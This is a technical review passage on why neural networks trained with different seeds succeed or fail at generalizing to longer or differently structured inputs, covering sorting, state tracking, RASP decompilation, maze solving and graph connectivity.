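Suppose every successful run scores 95% on long inputs, every failed run scores 5%, and only the probability of success changes with model size. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 23% | 5% |
| Medium | 45% | 45.5% | 5% |
| Large | 60% | 59% | 95% |
| Largest | 80% | 77% | 95% |

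No network gets about half of long inputs right, although the medium model's average is 45.5%. A successful small model is as good as a successful large one, so the averages rise with size because more runs succeed. The probability of success rises by only 15 percentage points between the medium and large models, but this is enough to move the most common score from 5% to 95%.

Someone who trains only one model of each size sees none of these columns. There is a 21% chance that the two smaller models fail and the two larger ones succeed, which would look like a sudden improvement with size. There is a 40% chance that some model fails even though a smaller one succeeds, which would look as if increasing size hurt performance.

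Reporting only the best runs, as Yang and colleagues did, also hides the success rate, which can be very low. Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, trained 50,000 copies of one recurrent network to apply two lookup tables in succession. Only 0.75% of them got more than 90% of unseen combinations right, so a researcher who trained ten would have had a 93% chance of finding no such network. Success depended on details such as the order of the tasks, not on the starting weights.

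### Why only some runs succeed

Weights that work at long lengths may be rarer than weights that work at short ones. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, Zhu and Chiang (2026) calculated what share of a one-layer transformer's possible weight settings, within a fixed range, solve a task on every input of length *n*. In the majority task, the network has to distinguish between counts of 1s that differ by one. As strings grow, that difference becomes a smaller fraction of the length, so the weights have to be more precise. The share of working settings shrinks in proportion to 1/(*n* log *n*). For the task of identifying the symbol at a given position, it shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*³.

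These formulas imply that the share of weight settings that work falls about 16-fold for majority and about 1,000-fold for the lookup task between length 51, the longest in training, and length 511. Networks trained with 20 seeds per task averaged 83% accuracy on majority and 60% on lookup at length 511, where guessing gives 50%. The results only partly match the formulas, which predict that the majority share shrinks much faster with one positional encoding, although accuracy was slightly higher with it. Training also does not pick weights at random, so the share of working settings is not the probability that a run succeeds.

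Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, suggest why larger models succeed more often. They followed ten training runs at each of five sizes of the language model Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights. One test required a model to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. Models gained this ability suddenly, at a different point in each run, and some small models never gained it. At 160 million weights and above, the model gained it in all ten runs at each size.

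The ability appeared at the same time as particular attention patterns. When Baherwani and colleagues copied those patterns into the last saved version of the model that still failed, that version gained most of the ability. In separate experiments on artificial tasks, networks with more attention heads learned the necessary patterns more efficiently, which would explain a rising probability of success. However, none of these experiments tested inputs longer than those in training.

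### What a cluster contains

Two clusters of scores suggest that training has two typical outcomes, but they do not show what those outcomes are. Any wrong answer scores zero, so the failed addition networks might share one wrong rule or go wrong in many different ways.

A low score is more informative when we know which other rule fits the training data. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the first auxiliary. Given "The dog that can't swim will bark", the correct rule produces "Will the dog that can't swim bark?" and the other produces "Can't the dog that swim will bark?" On test sentences that separate the rules, most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0% because they consistently followed the other rule. Three-layer networks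 clustered around 70%, so they followed neither rule.

Training runs can cluster around an unexpected rule even when researchers already have candidate rules in mind. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* describes 270 transformers trained on bracket strings that a nesting rule and a counting rule classify the same way. On strings where the rules disagree, most networks followed one or the other, but a third group accepted strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. The networks in this group were almost perfect on familiar strings, but their rule gets half of the unbalanced training strings wrong, so they must have used it only on unfamiliar ones. The researchers suspect that the rule was left over from early in training. They found the group by comparing the networks' outputs string by string. When researchers can't list the candidate rules in advance,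 as with the two kinds of sorting network that Gatmiry and colleagues found, they have to look inside the networks.

### Reducing the spread in a recurrent network

A small design change can make runs more alike without changing the data. Goo, Yun and Jung (2026), in *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, trained three-layer recurrent networks to add digits from 0 to 4 and keep the remainder after division by 5. At each step, the network computes a change to write into its memory. In the modified version, the top layer also attends to the changes proposed over the previous 40 steps and uses them to make a small correction before writing. A control version widened the top layer's existing attention, which reads the network's state after the memory update. All versions trained on sequences of length up to 40, with the same seven seeds. The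 table gives average accuracy and the standard deviation across seeds. Guessing scores 20%.

| Version | Length 40 | Length 80 | Length 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.8% ± 0.6 | 69.2% ± 22.4 | 33.3% ± 16.3 |
| Attention to memory writes | 99.2% ± 0.4 | 70.8% ± 8.3 | 30.7% ± 15.1 |
| Wider attention to the state | 99.1% ± 1.2 | 74.8% ± 6.2 | 29.8% ± 14.6 |

At length 80, attention to memory writes cut the standard deviation by 63% and left the average almost unchanged. The two weakest runs improved from 33% and 44% to 62% and 66%, but the other five got worse. The control did better on both measures, so the benefit is not specific to memory writes. Switching off the correction after training made almost no difference, which suggests that it affected what the networks learned. The benefit had disappeared by length 160.

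Seven runs are too few to measure a spread well, and two of the original version's runs produced most of its spread. Without them, its standard deviation would be about 9 points. Goo and colleagues chose the strength of the correction partly because it gave a small spread on the first three seeds. The reduction still held on the four seeds they added later, where the standard deviation fell from about 25 points to about 10. But a small spread can also mean that all the runs failed. With the wider attention in the bottom layer instead of the top, three runs all scored 19% or 20% at length 80.

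### Models too expensive to repeat

Developers rarely train a large model more than once. *Pythia* (2023) estimates that training its family of language models with 25 random seeds would cost about $10 million, so its developers trained each model once. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine seeds at each of five sizes, stopping at 410 million weights because of the cost. Average scores on ordinary benchmarks were similar across seeds, apart from two unusual runs, but the models agreed only moderately on individual answers. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark scores among eight runs of models with 1.3 billion weights, and the differences remained when only the starting weights varied.

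Zhao and colleagues used a substitute for repeated training that takes less compute. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, and randomized the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer. They then trained the whole model further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. They did this 80 times with different random weights. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, the models split into two clusters. Models in one cluster scored near 0% because they did not answer in the required format, while those in the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B consistently scored around 25% or higher.

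This result shows that chance can split versions of a pretrained language model into clusters, as it does with small transformers trained from scratch. It cannot show how much a second full training run would differ, because all 80 models kept their other layers from the same original run. The clusters also reflect whether a model relearned an answer format from limited data, which is different from applying a rule to longer inputs. When a large model fails on long inputs, researchers usually have no second run to show whether another seed would have succeeded.

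## What is found inside networks that pass and fail

Researchers can sometimes tell what a small network learned in each training run by examining its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer and position to produce its answer.

### Three methods

Researchers probe a trained network by training a much simpler model, called a probe, to predict a quantity such as the number of open brackets from the network's activations. The network itself stays unchanged. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

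Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in particular activations. Researchers run the network on two inputs with different answers, copy some of the activations from the first run into the second, and measure how far the output shifts towards the first input's answer. The transplant by Liang and colleagues, described in the discussion of repairs, was a test of this kind.

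Ablation, which disables part of a network by replacing its output with zero or another constant, can affect some inputs more than others. Among the sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues that failed on random lists when their second attention layer was disabled, most still chose the next number correctly every time it was exactly one larger than the current number. These networks needed the layer for only some steps of the sort, which the overall score would have hidden.

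### Rewriting a transformer as a program

Good scores on tasks with short programs support the RASP-L conjecture but do not show that the networks contain such programs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) looked for the programs directly by translating trained transformers into a variant of RASP.

The translation first turns every route that information can take through the layers into a variable. The resulting program gives the same outputs as the network, provided that the network's layer normalization behaves almost like a fixed linear operation. But it is far too long to read, with more than 16 million lines for a four-layer network trained to find the most frequent symbol in a string.

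An automatic procedure then removes as much of the program as it can while keeping the outputs close to the network's. Where possible, it also replaces learned tables of numbers with simple operations such as "select the previous position". For the most-frequent-symbol network, three lines remained, which compute how often each symbol occurs and choose the most frequent one. A one-layer network trained on the same task started with 56 lines and ended with the same three.

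One of the extracted programs is for brackets nested at most four deep (rule B in the opening example). At each point in a string, the network has to say which symbols may come next. The program first computes what share of the symbols so far are opening brackets, closing brackets and the single marker that starts every string. It then applies three tests:

- It allows an opening bracket if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the marker's share.
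- It allows a closing bracket if there are more opening than closing brackets.
- It allows the string to end if the two shares are equal.

| String so far | Marker | Opening | Closing | What may come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `((()` | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | Either bracket |
| `((((` | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | Closing bracket only |
| `(())` | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | Opening bracket or end |

Attention computes averages, so it gives the network shares instead of counts. There is always exactly one marker, so dividing the difference between the bracket shares by the marker's share gives the current depth. In the first row, for example, the difference is 2/5 and the marker's share is 1/5, so the depth is 2. This is the capped counter described earlier, and it doesn't depend on the length of the string. However, the marker's share shrinks as the string grows, reaching 1/151 after 150 symbols, so the tests need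 increasing precision. That may be why the network's accuracy fell from 100% to 98.3% on the longest strings.

Part of this program is still a piece of the original network. The automatic procedure found no simple operation that could replace the three tests, so the researchers worked them out from that piece's outputs on sample inputs. Across all the extracted programs, simple operations replaced only 34% of the steps that select positions for attention and 19% of the steps that process each position separately, so people still had to interpret the rest.

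### Which networks yield programs

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages at lengths up to 50, and tested them at lengths 51 to 150. For each task, they chose the network that did best on long inputs and tried to extract a program from it. They counted the extraction as successful if the program made the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of random inputs up to length 150. Because the program is compared with the network's answers rather than the correct ones, a program for a failing network has to reproduce its errors.

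| | Networks that generalized | Programs extracted | Networks that did not generalize | Programs extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. For copying without repeats, the extracted program was the one Zhou and colleagues had proposed when they made their conjecture. It looks in the original string for the symbol it has just written and outputs the symbol that follows. Repeated symbols cause trouble because the symbol just written then appears in several places.

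Two of the six networks that did not generalize are weak evidence about shortcuts, because they had not learned the task at the training lengths either. The addition network got only half of short sums right, and one of the formal-language networks scored 68%. A better comparison uses only networks that were perfect at the training lengths. On five tasks, the researchers had one such network that generalized and one that did not. They could extract a program from every network that generalized and from none of the others. On counting, for example, a two-layer network scored 99.3% at lengths 101 to 150 and yielded a program, while a one-layer network scored 0% and did not.

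The researchers also trained ten networks with different seeds on each of the eight algorithmic tasks. Here "generalized" means at least 90% accuracy at lengths 101 to 150.

| Task | Generalized (of 10) | Program extracted (of 10) | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majority tasks | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
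| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pair of symbols | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated symbol | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Reversing, no repeated symbol | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Networks that generalize usually also yield a program, but at least three generalized without yielding one, and at least three others yielded one without generalizing. When a network yields a program without generalizing, the program need not be a shortcut. For example, a network that is perfect up to length 100 and 80% accurate beyond it does not count as generalizing, but it would agree with a correct program on about 93% of inputs up to length 150.

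### What a failed extraction means

Huang and colleagues argue that a network that fails on longer inputs probably has no short program to find, so a failed extraction is evidence about the network. They acknowledge that the method can miss a program that is there, and several of their results suggest that it sometimes does.

The five formal-language networks that generalized without yielding a program were all 100% accurate at lengths 101 to 150. The translation requires layer normalization to behave like a fixed linear operation, and in all five networks it did not. One of these networks had learned brackets nested at most three deep. For limits of two, four and twelve, the method produced three programs, all variants of one algorithm. The depth-three network may have used an unusual algorithm, or it may have used the same one in a form that the method cannot handle.

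Saved versions of a network that learned to copy strings without repeats support the same conclusion. The method failed on an earlier version that was 99.2% accurate at lengths 51 to 100 and 81% accurate at lengths 101 to 150. It succeeded on the final version, which scored 100% and 99.1% at those lengths. The earlier version probably already contained most of the same algorithm in a less tidy form, since it copied nearly every string of up to twice the training length.

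Extraction can also fail because the program must match the network's errors on long inputs. The researchers repeated the extraction on six networks that were nearly perfect at the training lengths but poor at lengths 101 to 150, this time using only lengths up to 50. Three of the networks now yielded programs. These programs describe the networks compactly on short inputs but stop matching them on longer ones, so they do not explain the networks' errors. The other three networks still yielded no programs, even on inputs they answered almost perfectly.

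One failed extraction may be a useful warning about high scores on long strings. It involved a network trained on a language equivalent to the flip-flop task, which has no C-RASP program and on which Liu and colleagues' transformers made scattered errors. The network scored 100% on long strings, but Huang and colleagues did not test it on strings with unusually long gaps, so we cannot tell from the score whether it learned the rule.

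### Two algorithms for tracking rearrangements

Extraction produces a whole program without requiring a guess about what it will be. Another approach is to list the algorithms a network might use, work out what results each would produce in a probing or patching experiment, and check which one fits. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, did this for the task of tracking three or five objects through rearrangements. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia language models on sequences of 100 rearrangements to give the order of the objects after each one.

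Suppose three objects start in the order ABC, and the moves are: swap the first two, move the last to the front, swap the last two, swap the first two. Following them one at a time gives BAC, CBA, CAB and finally ACB. The models have too few layers to use one per move, but they can combine neighbouring moves in pairs, as in the computational shortcut for parity:

| Round | Moves |
|---|---|
| Start | Swap first two; last to front; swap last two; swap first two |
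| 1 | Swap first and third; last to front |
| 2 | Swap last two |

Applying the single remaining move to ABC gives ACB. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm because it relies on moves giving the same result however they are grouped, as long as their order stays the same.

The second algorithm, called the parity-associative algorithm, first finds the parity of the overall rearrangement, meaning whether it is equivalent to an odd or an even number of swaps. A single swap is odd, while moving the last of three objects to the front is even because it takes two swaps. The example has three odd moves, so the result must be odd, which leaves ACB, BAC and CBA. The network can find this parity in a few layers by counting the odd moves, regardless of their order. It then combines neighbouring moves to choose among the remaining three arrangements.

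To tell the two algorithms apart, Li and colleagues changed the first move of a sequence and then patched in activations from the original sequence, layer by layer. Under the associative algorithm, information about the first move travels forward in jumps that double in length, so the researchers should have to restore roughly twice as many positions with each layer to recover the original answer. Some models fitted this pattern. In others, restoring activations in the middle layers recovered part of the original answer but left its parity wrong, because the parity of the altered sequence had already reached the last position.

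Probes separated the models into the same two groups. In the second group, a probe on an early layer gave the correct order of three objects a probability of about one third, as expected if the layer encodes only the parity. Some attention heads in these models attended mainly to odd moves, and no heads in the first group did.

In several associative models, a linear probe could not recover the parity at any layer, even though these models gave the full order correctly and the order determines the parity. A failed probe therefore shows only that the information is not in a form that the probe can decode. Li and colleagues also caution that a model can match an algorithm's predicted pattern without using exactly that algorithm. Their results are stronger as evidence against the alternative algorithms, since no model showed signs of following the moves one by one.

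### When half of the answer is still right

Associative and parity-associative models were both almost perfect up to a certain length, usually close to the training length, and much worse beyond it. Li and colleagues defined the cutoff as the length at which accuracy falls below 98%, and measured it separately for the full order and for its parity. In associative models the two cutoffs were the same. In parity-associative models, parity stayed correct at lengths where the full order was already wrong, and the cutoff for the full order generally came earlier than in associative models.

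These models succeed at one part of a valid algorithm, counting parity, and fail at the other, picking out one order from those with the right parity. The parity count stays accurate at longer lengths than the second part does, although parity is a standard example of a task on which transformers fail at longer lengths. The researchers suspect that the second part relies on memorization or rough rules. A score for the full order would not show that the parity was still right.

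An additional experiment started with short sequences and lengthened them in stages. All five GPT-2 models were perfect after training on up to 25 moves. The two that used the associative algorithm could already handle 50 moves, while the three that used parity could not. Even the associative algorithm has a limit in a network with a fixed number of layers, because each layer at most doubles the number of moves combined. Twelve layers can therefore combine at most 4,096 moves.

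Which algorithm a model learned depended mainly on its architecture and initial weights, and hardly at all on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on ordinary text, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. In some cases, changing only the order of the training data changed which algorithm a model learned.

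Li and colleagues could control which algorithm models learned by first training them on a preliminary task. Randomly initialized models that first learned to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm. The same task also switched Pythia models already trained on text away from the associative algorithm. In contrast, models that first predicted the next symbol in artificial documents where certain moves tended to occur together all learned the associative algorithm. Documents with random moves made no difference, so the effect did not come from extra training alone. It remains unclear why statistical patterns in unrelated documents should favour the better algorithm.

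### Two ways of sorting

The sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues also divide into two types, although all of them sort random lists of 16 numbers perfectly. The "two-stage" networks need their second attention layer, unlike the "single-stage" networks, and only they sort much longer lists.

A network sorts by repeatedly finding the smallest number larger than the one it has just written. In single-stage networks, attention covers about 3.6 candidates on average at the training length, and later parts of the network pick one. Picking the right one is harder when the candidates are close in value, as they are in the shuffled runs of consecutive numbers on which these networks fail. A random list of 16 numbers from 1 to 256 is a shuffled run of this kind about once in 4 × 10²² lists.

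Longer lists bring the numbers closer together. If a list has *K* different numbers between 1 and *N*, the average gap between neighbours in sorted order is (*N* + 1)/(*K* + 1). The share of gaps that equal 1 is *K*/*N*. For *N* = 256, this gives:

| Length of list | Average gap | Gaps equal to 1 | Sets of four consecutive numbers per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 0.003 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 13% | 0.05 |
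| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 0.9 |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 15 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | 253 |

Even at length 16, the average list has about one pair of numbers with a small gap between them. Larger groups of closely spaced numbers are rare in training, where only about one list in 380 contains four consecutive numbers. A list of 128 typically contains many such sets, and a list of 256 includes every number in shuffled order.

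In two-stage networks, the first attention layer deals mainly with small gaps and the second with larger ones. Forcing the second layer to attend to a different number nearly always made the network write that number instead, whatever the gap. Forcing the first layer's direct contribution had an effect at small gaps, but almost none once the gap reached 20. At intermediate gaps, the first layer also seems to pass on a rough upper limit for the next number, so the second layer has to search only a narrow range. At eight times the training length, the first layer of two-stage networks was still attending to only about 3 candidates, compared with almost 9 in single-stage networks.

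Training on longer lists fixed this weakness but created the opposite one. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 64 numbers could sort consecutive numbers perfectly. But as the training lists got longer, the largest gap a network could cross shrank, because large gaps became rarer in training. Longer lists can therefore be easier for such a network, which may explain an odd result in the program-extraction study. A one-layer sorting network that Huang and colleagues trained on lists of up to 50 numbers, drawn from 150, scored 97.8% at the training lengths and 100% on longer lists.

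### Choosing the solution, and whether simpler is better

Small changes to the starting weights can determine which type of sorting network emerges. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 100 networks per setting with numbers up to 128. When the starting weights in both layers were random with a standard deviation of 0.01, 26% of the networks became two-stage. All of them did when the second layer's standard deviation was raised to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012 instead. The researchers suggest that a layer with larger starting weights learns faster, so a first layer with larger weights can solve the whole task before the second becomes useful.

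This takes much less computation than training many networks and keeping the best, but it requires knowing which solution is better. The simpler, single-stage networks generalize worse than two-stage networks in sorting, but better on long lists when the task is to find the smallest number. In that task, two-stage networks go wrong when many numbers lie close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. They handle repeated numbers better than single-stage networks, but this helps them less on longer lists. On a third task, paying out an amount with the largest coins that fit, networks that relied more on the second layer tended to generalize better, as in sorting, though less consistently.

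These results count against judging a solution by how many layers it uses. They are weaker evidence against the RASP-L conjecture, which measures simplicity by program length. A single-stage network uses fewer layers, but its way of choosing among candidates might take a long program to describe. Nobody has measured the program lengths of the two solutions. The sorting result also depends on the network having just one attention head per layer. With two heads per layer, single-stage networks sorted long lists too, and so did networks with only one layer.

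### Predicting errors from a reconstructed method

If researchers have correctly identified a network's method, they should be able to predict which inputs it will get wrong. Zhang, Tigges and colleagues did this for adding 1 to a binary number in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (2023). The rule is to find the last 0, keep everything before it, change the 0 to a 1 and change the digits after it to 0s. For example, 1011 becomes 1100.

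Zhang and colleagues interfered with small transformers as the networks wrote their answers. When the researchers corrupted digits that a network had already written, it could still complete the rest correctly. When they moved the position code that marked the last digit to be copied, the network started writing a 1 followed by 0s from the new position. It was therefore relying more on positions than on the digits it had written. The researchers inferred from such tests that the network works out from the input where copying should end, copies up to that point, writes a 1, and then writes 0s until it reaches a stopping position.

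This method cannot correctly handle a number made up entirely of 1s. Such a number has no 0 to change and nothing to copy, and the answer is one digit longer than the input, as when 111 becomes 1000. The place where copying should end lies before the start of the number. The network writes the first 1 but stops one digit too soon, giving 100. It failed on every number of this kind, and 91% of all its errors were exactly one missing 0. *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (2024), a later version of the study, describes accuracy elsewhere as near perfect.

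The reconstruction accounts for 91% of the errors at one learning rate. Ordinary test results also showed that errors were concentrated on the numbers with the longest carries, so this result was not entirely a prediction. The reconstruction adds the exact form of the errors and a reason for them, which makes it a demanding check on the proposed method.

The network fails on one input of every length, including short ones. The largest training set, the numbers from 1 to 131,072, contains 17 of these inputs. A randomly drawn 17-digit number has about a 1 in 65,536 chance of being the failing one, but someone who knew the network's method could write it down immediately.

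The networks' method also depended on how the researchers wrote the numbers. With the digits in reverse order, networks wrote 0s until they had written a 1, then copied the remaining digits. When Zhang and colleagues changed one of the 0s to a 1, the network started copying early and copied the rest without error in 93% of cases. On a harder task, listing the contents of a branching tree, they found tricks that worked only at particular depths, but could not predict most of the errors from any single method.

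## Tests that change something other than length

Some failures show up without longer inputs. The transformers that added 1 to a binary number failed on one input of every length, and single-stage sorting networks failed on short runs of consecutive numbers. A network can also succeed on much larger inputs while following an unintended rule, if those inputs differ from the training inputs only in size. Researchers can check for this by keeping the size fixed and changing something else.

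### From small mazes to very large ones

Some of the most impressive successes on larger inputs have come from maze solving. The network is given a picture of a maze with a start and a goal and must mark the path between them. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks on small problems and let them run for more steps on harder ones. In each step, the same block of layers passes information between nearby squares, so larger mazes need more steps. After training on 9 × 9 mazes, these networks could solve 13 × 13 mazes, but their answers often deteriorated if they ran for too long.

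Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, made two changes. They gave the network a fresh copy of the maze at every step, and they trained it partly from half-finished solutions so that it could not rely on the number of steps taken. Their network also trained only on 9 × 9 mazes, but it solved about 97% of 59 × 59 mazes and 74 of 100 mazes at 201 × 201. In 20 of the 26 failures, it got a single pixel wrong out of 166,464. It solved an 801 × 801 maze in 20,000 steps. When the researchers replaced its internal state with one from a different maze, it still solved the maze in its input. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the network "autonomously synthesizes a scalable algorithm".

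The training and test mazes also had no loops, and the start always had only one way out. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, varied these two features separately. They tested two networks, PI-Net and the one from Bansal and colleagues. PI-Net, from a 2022 study by Anil and colleagues, updates its state until the state stops changing.

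| Test mazes | Network of Bansal and colleagues | PI-Net |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9, start in a dead end, no loops | 100% | 100% |
| Up to 99 × 99, start in a dead end, no loops | 100% at every size | Near perfect up to 59 × 59, then lower |
| 9 × 9, start anywhere, no loops | 72% | 94% |
| Start in a dead end, with loops | Falls rapidly as loops increase | Falls rapidly as loops increase |

In the third row, some starts were still in dead ends, which the first network handles perfectly, so its error rate on starts with several exits must be higher than 28%. Accuracy fell as the number of exits rose, and extra steps did not help. The share of failures stayed about the same in larger mazes, so this weakness has little to do with size. Knutson and colleagues found no pattern in the wrong answers, some of which were off by a pixel or two while others lacked large parts of the path.

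### Filling in dead ends

The failures on mazes with loops have a pattern. A maze without loops has only one route between any two squares. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an Alignment Forum post about research at FAR AI, points out that a network trained on such mazes therefore never has to look for the shortest path. It can also get the right answer by deleting everything that is not on the path.

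*Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* describes dead-end filling, which at each step discards every square that has only one remaining neighbour, except the start and the goal. In the maze below, S is the start, G is the goal and the lines are openings between squares.

```
        e
        |
S - a - b - G
    |
    c - d
```

The first step discards d and e, and the second discards c. Squares a and b still have two neighbours each, so the process stops and leaves the correct path, S–a–b–G. This works on a loop-free maze of any size.

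If there is also an opening between b and d, squares c and d have two neighbours each, so the rule discards only e. The answer contains the shortest path and the detour through c and d. Dead-end filling cannot remove a loop, because every square in a loop keeps at least two neighbours.

The FAR AI post retrains the network of Bansal and colleagues and plots its output at every step on a 33 × 33 maze. The network seems to rule out dead ends first and then work back from them to the junctions. *NeuralSolver* (2024) describes a similar progression from dead ends in a different recurrent network.

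Knutson and colleagues tested this account on about 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The first network's output exactly matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8% of them. Matches on loop-free mazes are weak evidence, because every correct method gives the same answer there. On mazes with loops, the network made the same mistakes as dead-end filling, which is much stronger evidence because there are many ways to get such a maze wrong. PI-Net rarely matched exactly, but its answers often looked like those of dead-end filling with a few pieces missing.

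Unlike dead-end filling, the network fails on many mazes whose start has several exits. If the start in the original example moves from S to a, dead-end filling discards S, d and e in the first step and c in the second, which leaves the correct path a–b–G. The network matches dead-end filling when the start is in a dead end, but nobody has identified the rule it follows elsewhere. Knutson and colleagues conclude that it partially learned an algorithm.

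Settling into a stable state was another supposed sign of a learned algorithm that turned out to be unreliable. Bansal and colleagues had observed that their network settled once it solved a problem. Knutson and colleagues ran it for more than 3,000 steps and found that on most mazes its state kept jumping between two points, even though the answer stayed correct. PI-Net always settled in these tests but made more mistakes on the largest mazes.

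### Which failures resemble goal misgeneralization

Knutson and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization may explain the failures they observed. This explanation fits the mazes with loops. "Find the shortest path" and "keep everything that is not in a dead end" give the same answers in training, and the network competently follows the second rule when the two give different answers. The agent that ran to the right-hand end of its level and mostly ignored the coin behaved similarly.

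The comparison is weaker when the start has several exits. Both rules give the correct answer there, so a network that gets it wrong is following neither the proxy nor the intended rule. Without evidence that it competently follows some third rule, this looks more like a capability failure. The word "goal" also doesn't quite fit a network that learned from pictures with correct answers. The FAR AI post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but describes its range of goals as too limited for it to be very useful for studying more capable optimizers.

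Loop-free training mazes allow dead-end filling, so adding loops might discourage it. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9 × 9 mazes with different amounts of looping. Even a very small amount greatly improved accuracy across the full set of test mazes. But as the training mazes became more varied, the networks became worse at solving larger ones, and their answers stopped resembling those of any algorithm the researchers could identify.

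One possible reason is that loops add a difficulty that grows with the size of the maze. Dead-end filling only requires counting neighbours, which works the same everywhere. Finding the shortest path around a loop requires comparing route lengths, and a large maze can contain two long routes that differ by only a few squares. Networks get little practice at this in a 9 × 9 maze. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would explain why networks handle small loops without learning a method that works on large ones.

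### Connected or merely well connected

A similar contrast appears in transformers that decide which nodes in a graph are connected. A graph is a network of points, called nodes, joined by links, and two nodes are connected if some chain of links joins them. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers on a billion random 20-node graphs, where each pair of nodes had an 8% chance of a direct link. They counted the transformer as correct on a graph only if it was right about every pair.

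The transformers were almost perfect on new random graphs. Ye and colleagues then tested them on two other kinds of graph, also with 20 nodes. One was two separate chains of ten nodes. The other was two separate ten-node cliques, groups in which every node links directly to all the others. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on both, and neither more layers nor an extensive search for better training settings helped.

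The transformers had relied on a heuristic based on degree, the number of links a node has. Random graphs of this kind usually have one large connected group, and nodes with many links tend to be in it, so two such nodes are probably connected. In two cliques, every node has nine links, so the heuristic classifies all 190 pairs as connected, although the 100 pairs with one node in each clique are not. In two chains, nearly every node has two links, so degree cannot distinguish pairs within a chain from pairs across chains.

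Random testing would almost never expose this. At these settings, about three in a billion random graphs consist of two ten-node chains, and a billion graphs would almost certainly include none made of two ten-node cliques.

### How far a transformer can follow a path

The intended algorithm follows links from node to node. It starts with a matrix *A* that has a 1 for every pair of directly linked nodes and for every node paired with itself. Multiplying *A* by itself *k* − 1 times gives *A*ᵏ, whose entry for two nodes is positive exactly when a path of at most *k* links joins them.

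An attention layer can triple the distance covered. Suppose the network already knows, for every node, which others lie within *m* links. Attention can compare two nodes and find that they have a node in common within that range, which means they are at most 2*m* links apart. It can then pass on what the second node knows, which extends another *m* links. In terms of the table:

*A*ᵐ · *A*ᵐ · *A*ᵐ = *A*³ᵐ

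The network starts with direct links, so it can cover 3 links after one layer, 9 after two and 3ᴸ after *L* layers. Ye and colleagues call this limit the network's capacity. They prove that, if graphs have enough nodes, a simplified transformer with no negative weights can solve every graph in which any two connected nodes are at most 3ᴸ links apart, but must fail on some graph where two are 3ᴸ + 1 links apart. Trained transformers with two and three layers also had limits of 9 and 27 links.

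The ends of a ten-node chain are exactly 9 links apart, so two layers are enough for the two-chain test. The original transformers failed because of what they had learned, which Ye and colleagues attribute to training on graphs beyond the models' capacity.

If the shortest path between two nodes in a training graph has 12 links, a two-layer transformer cannot follow it, but the correct answer is still "connected". Training can then reduce the error only by strengthening a method that ignores paths, such as the degree heuristic. Training on disconnected graphs tends to weaken the heuristic, because it wrongly predicts that nodes with many links are connected even when they are in separate groups. In the simplified transformer, the weights split into a part that follows links and a part that computes degree statistics. Both parts grow early in training, and then the mix of training graphs determines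 whether the degree part disappears or keeps growing.

If this explanation is right, removing the graphs beyond a network's capacity from training should help, and it did. In a one-layer simplified transformer, nearly all the weight moved to the part that follows links. Standard two-layer transformers trained only on graphs within the 9-link limit succeeded on two chains and did better on two cliques. The training graphs still had 20 nodes, and the test graphs were the same ones earlier transformers had failed on.

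Removing too many of the longer-path graphs from training was harmful. A one-layer transformer has a capacity of 3 links. When its training graphs had no shortest path longer than 2 links, it solved short chains but failed on slightly longer ones within its capacity. When training included graphs with paths of 4 links, it had trouble with both. But a few graphs beyond its capacity did no harm, as long as the part that follows links held roughly 90% of the weight.

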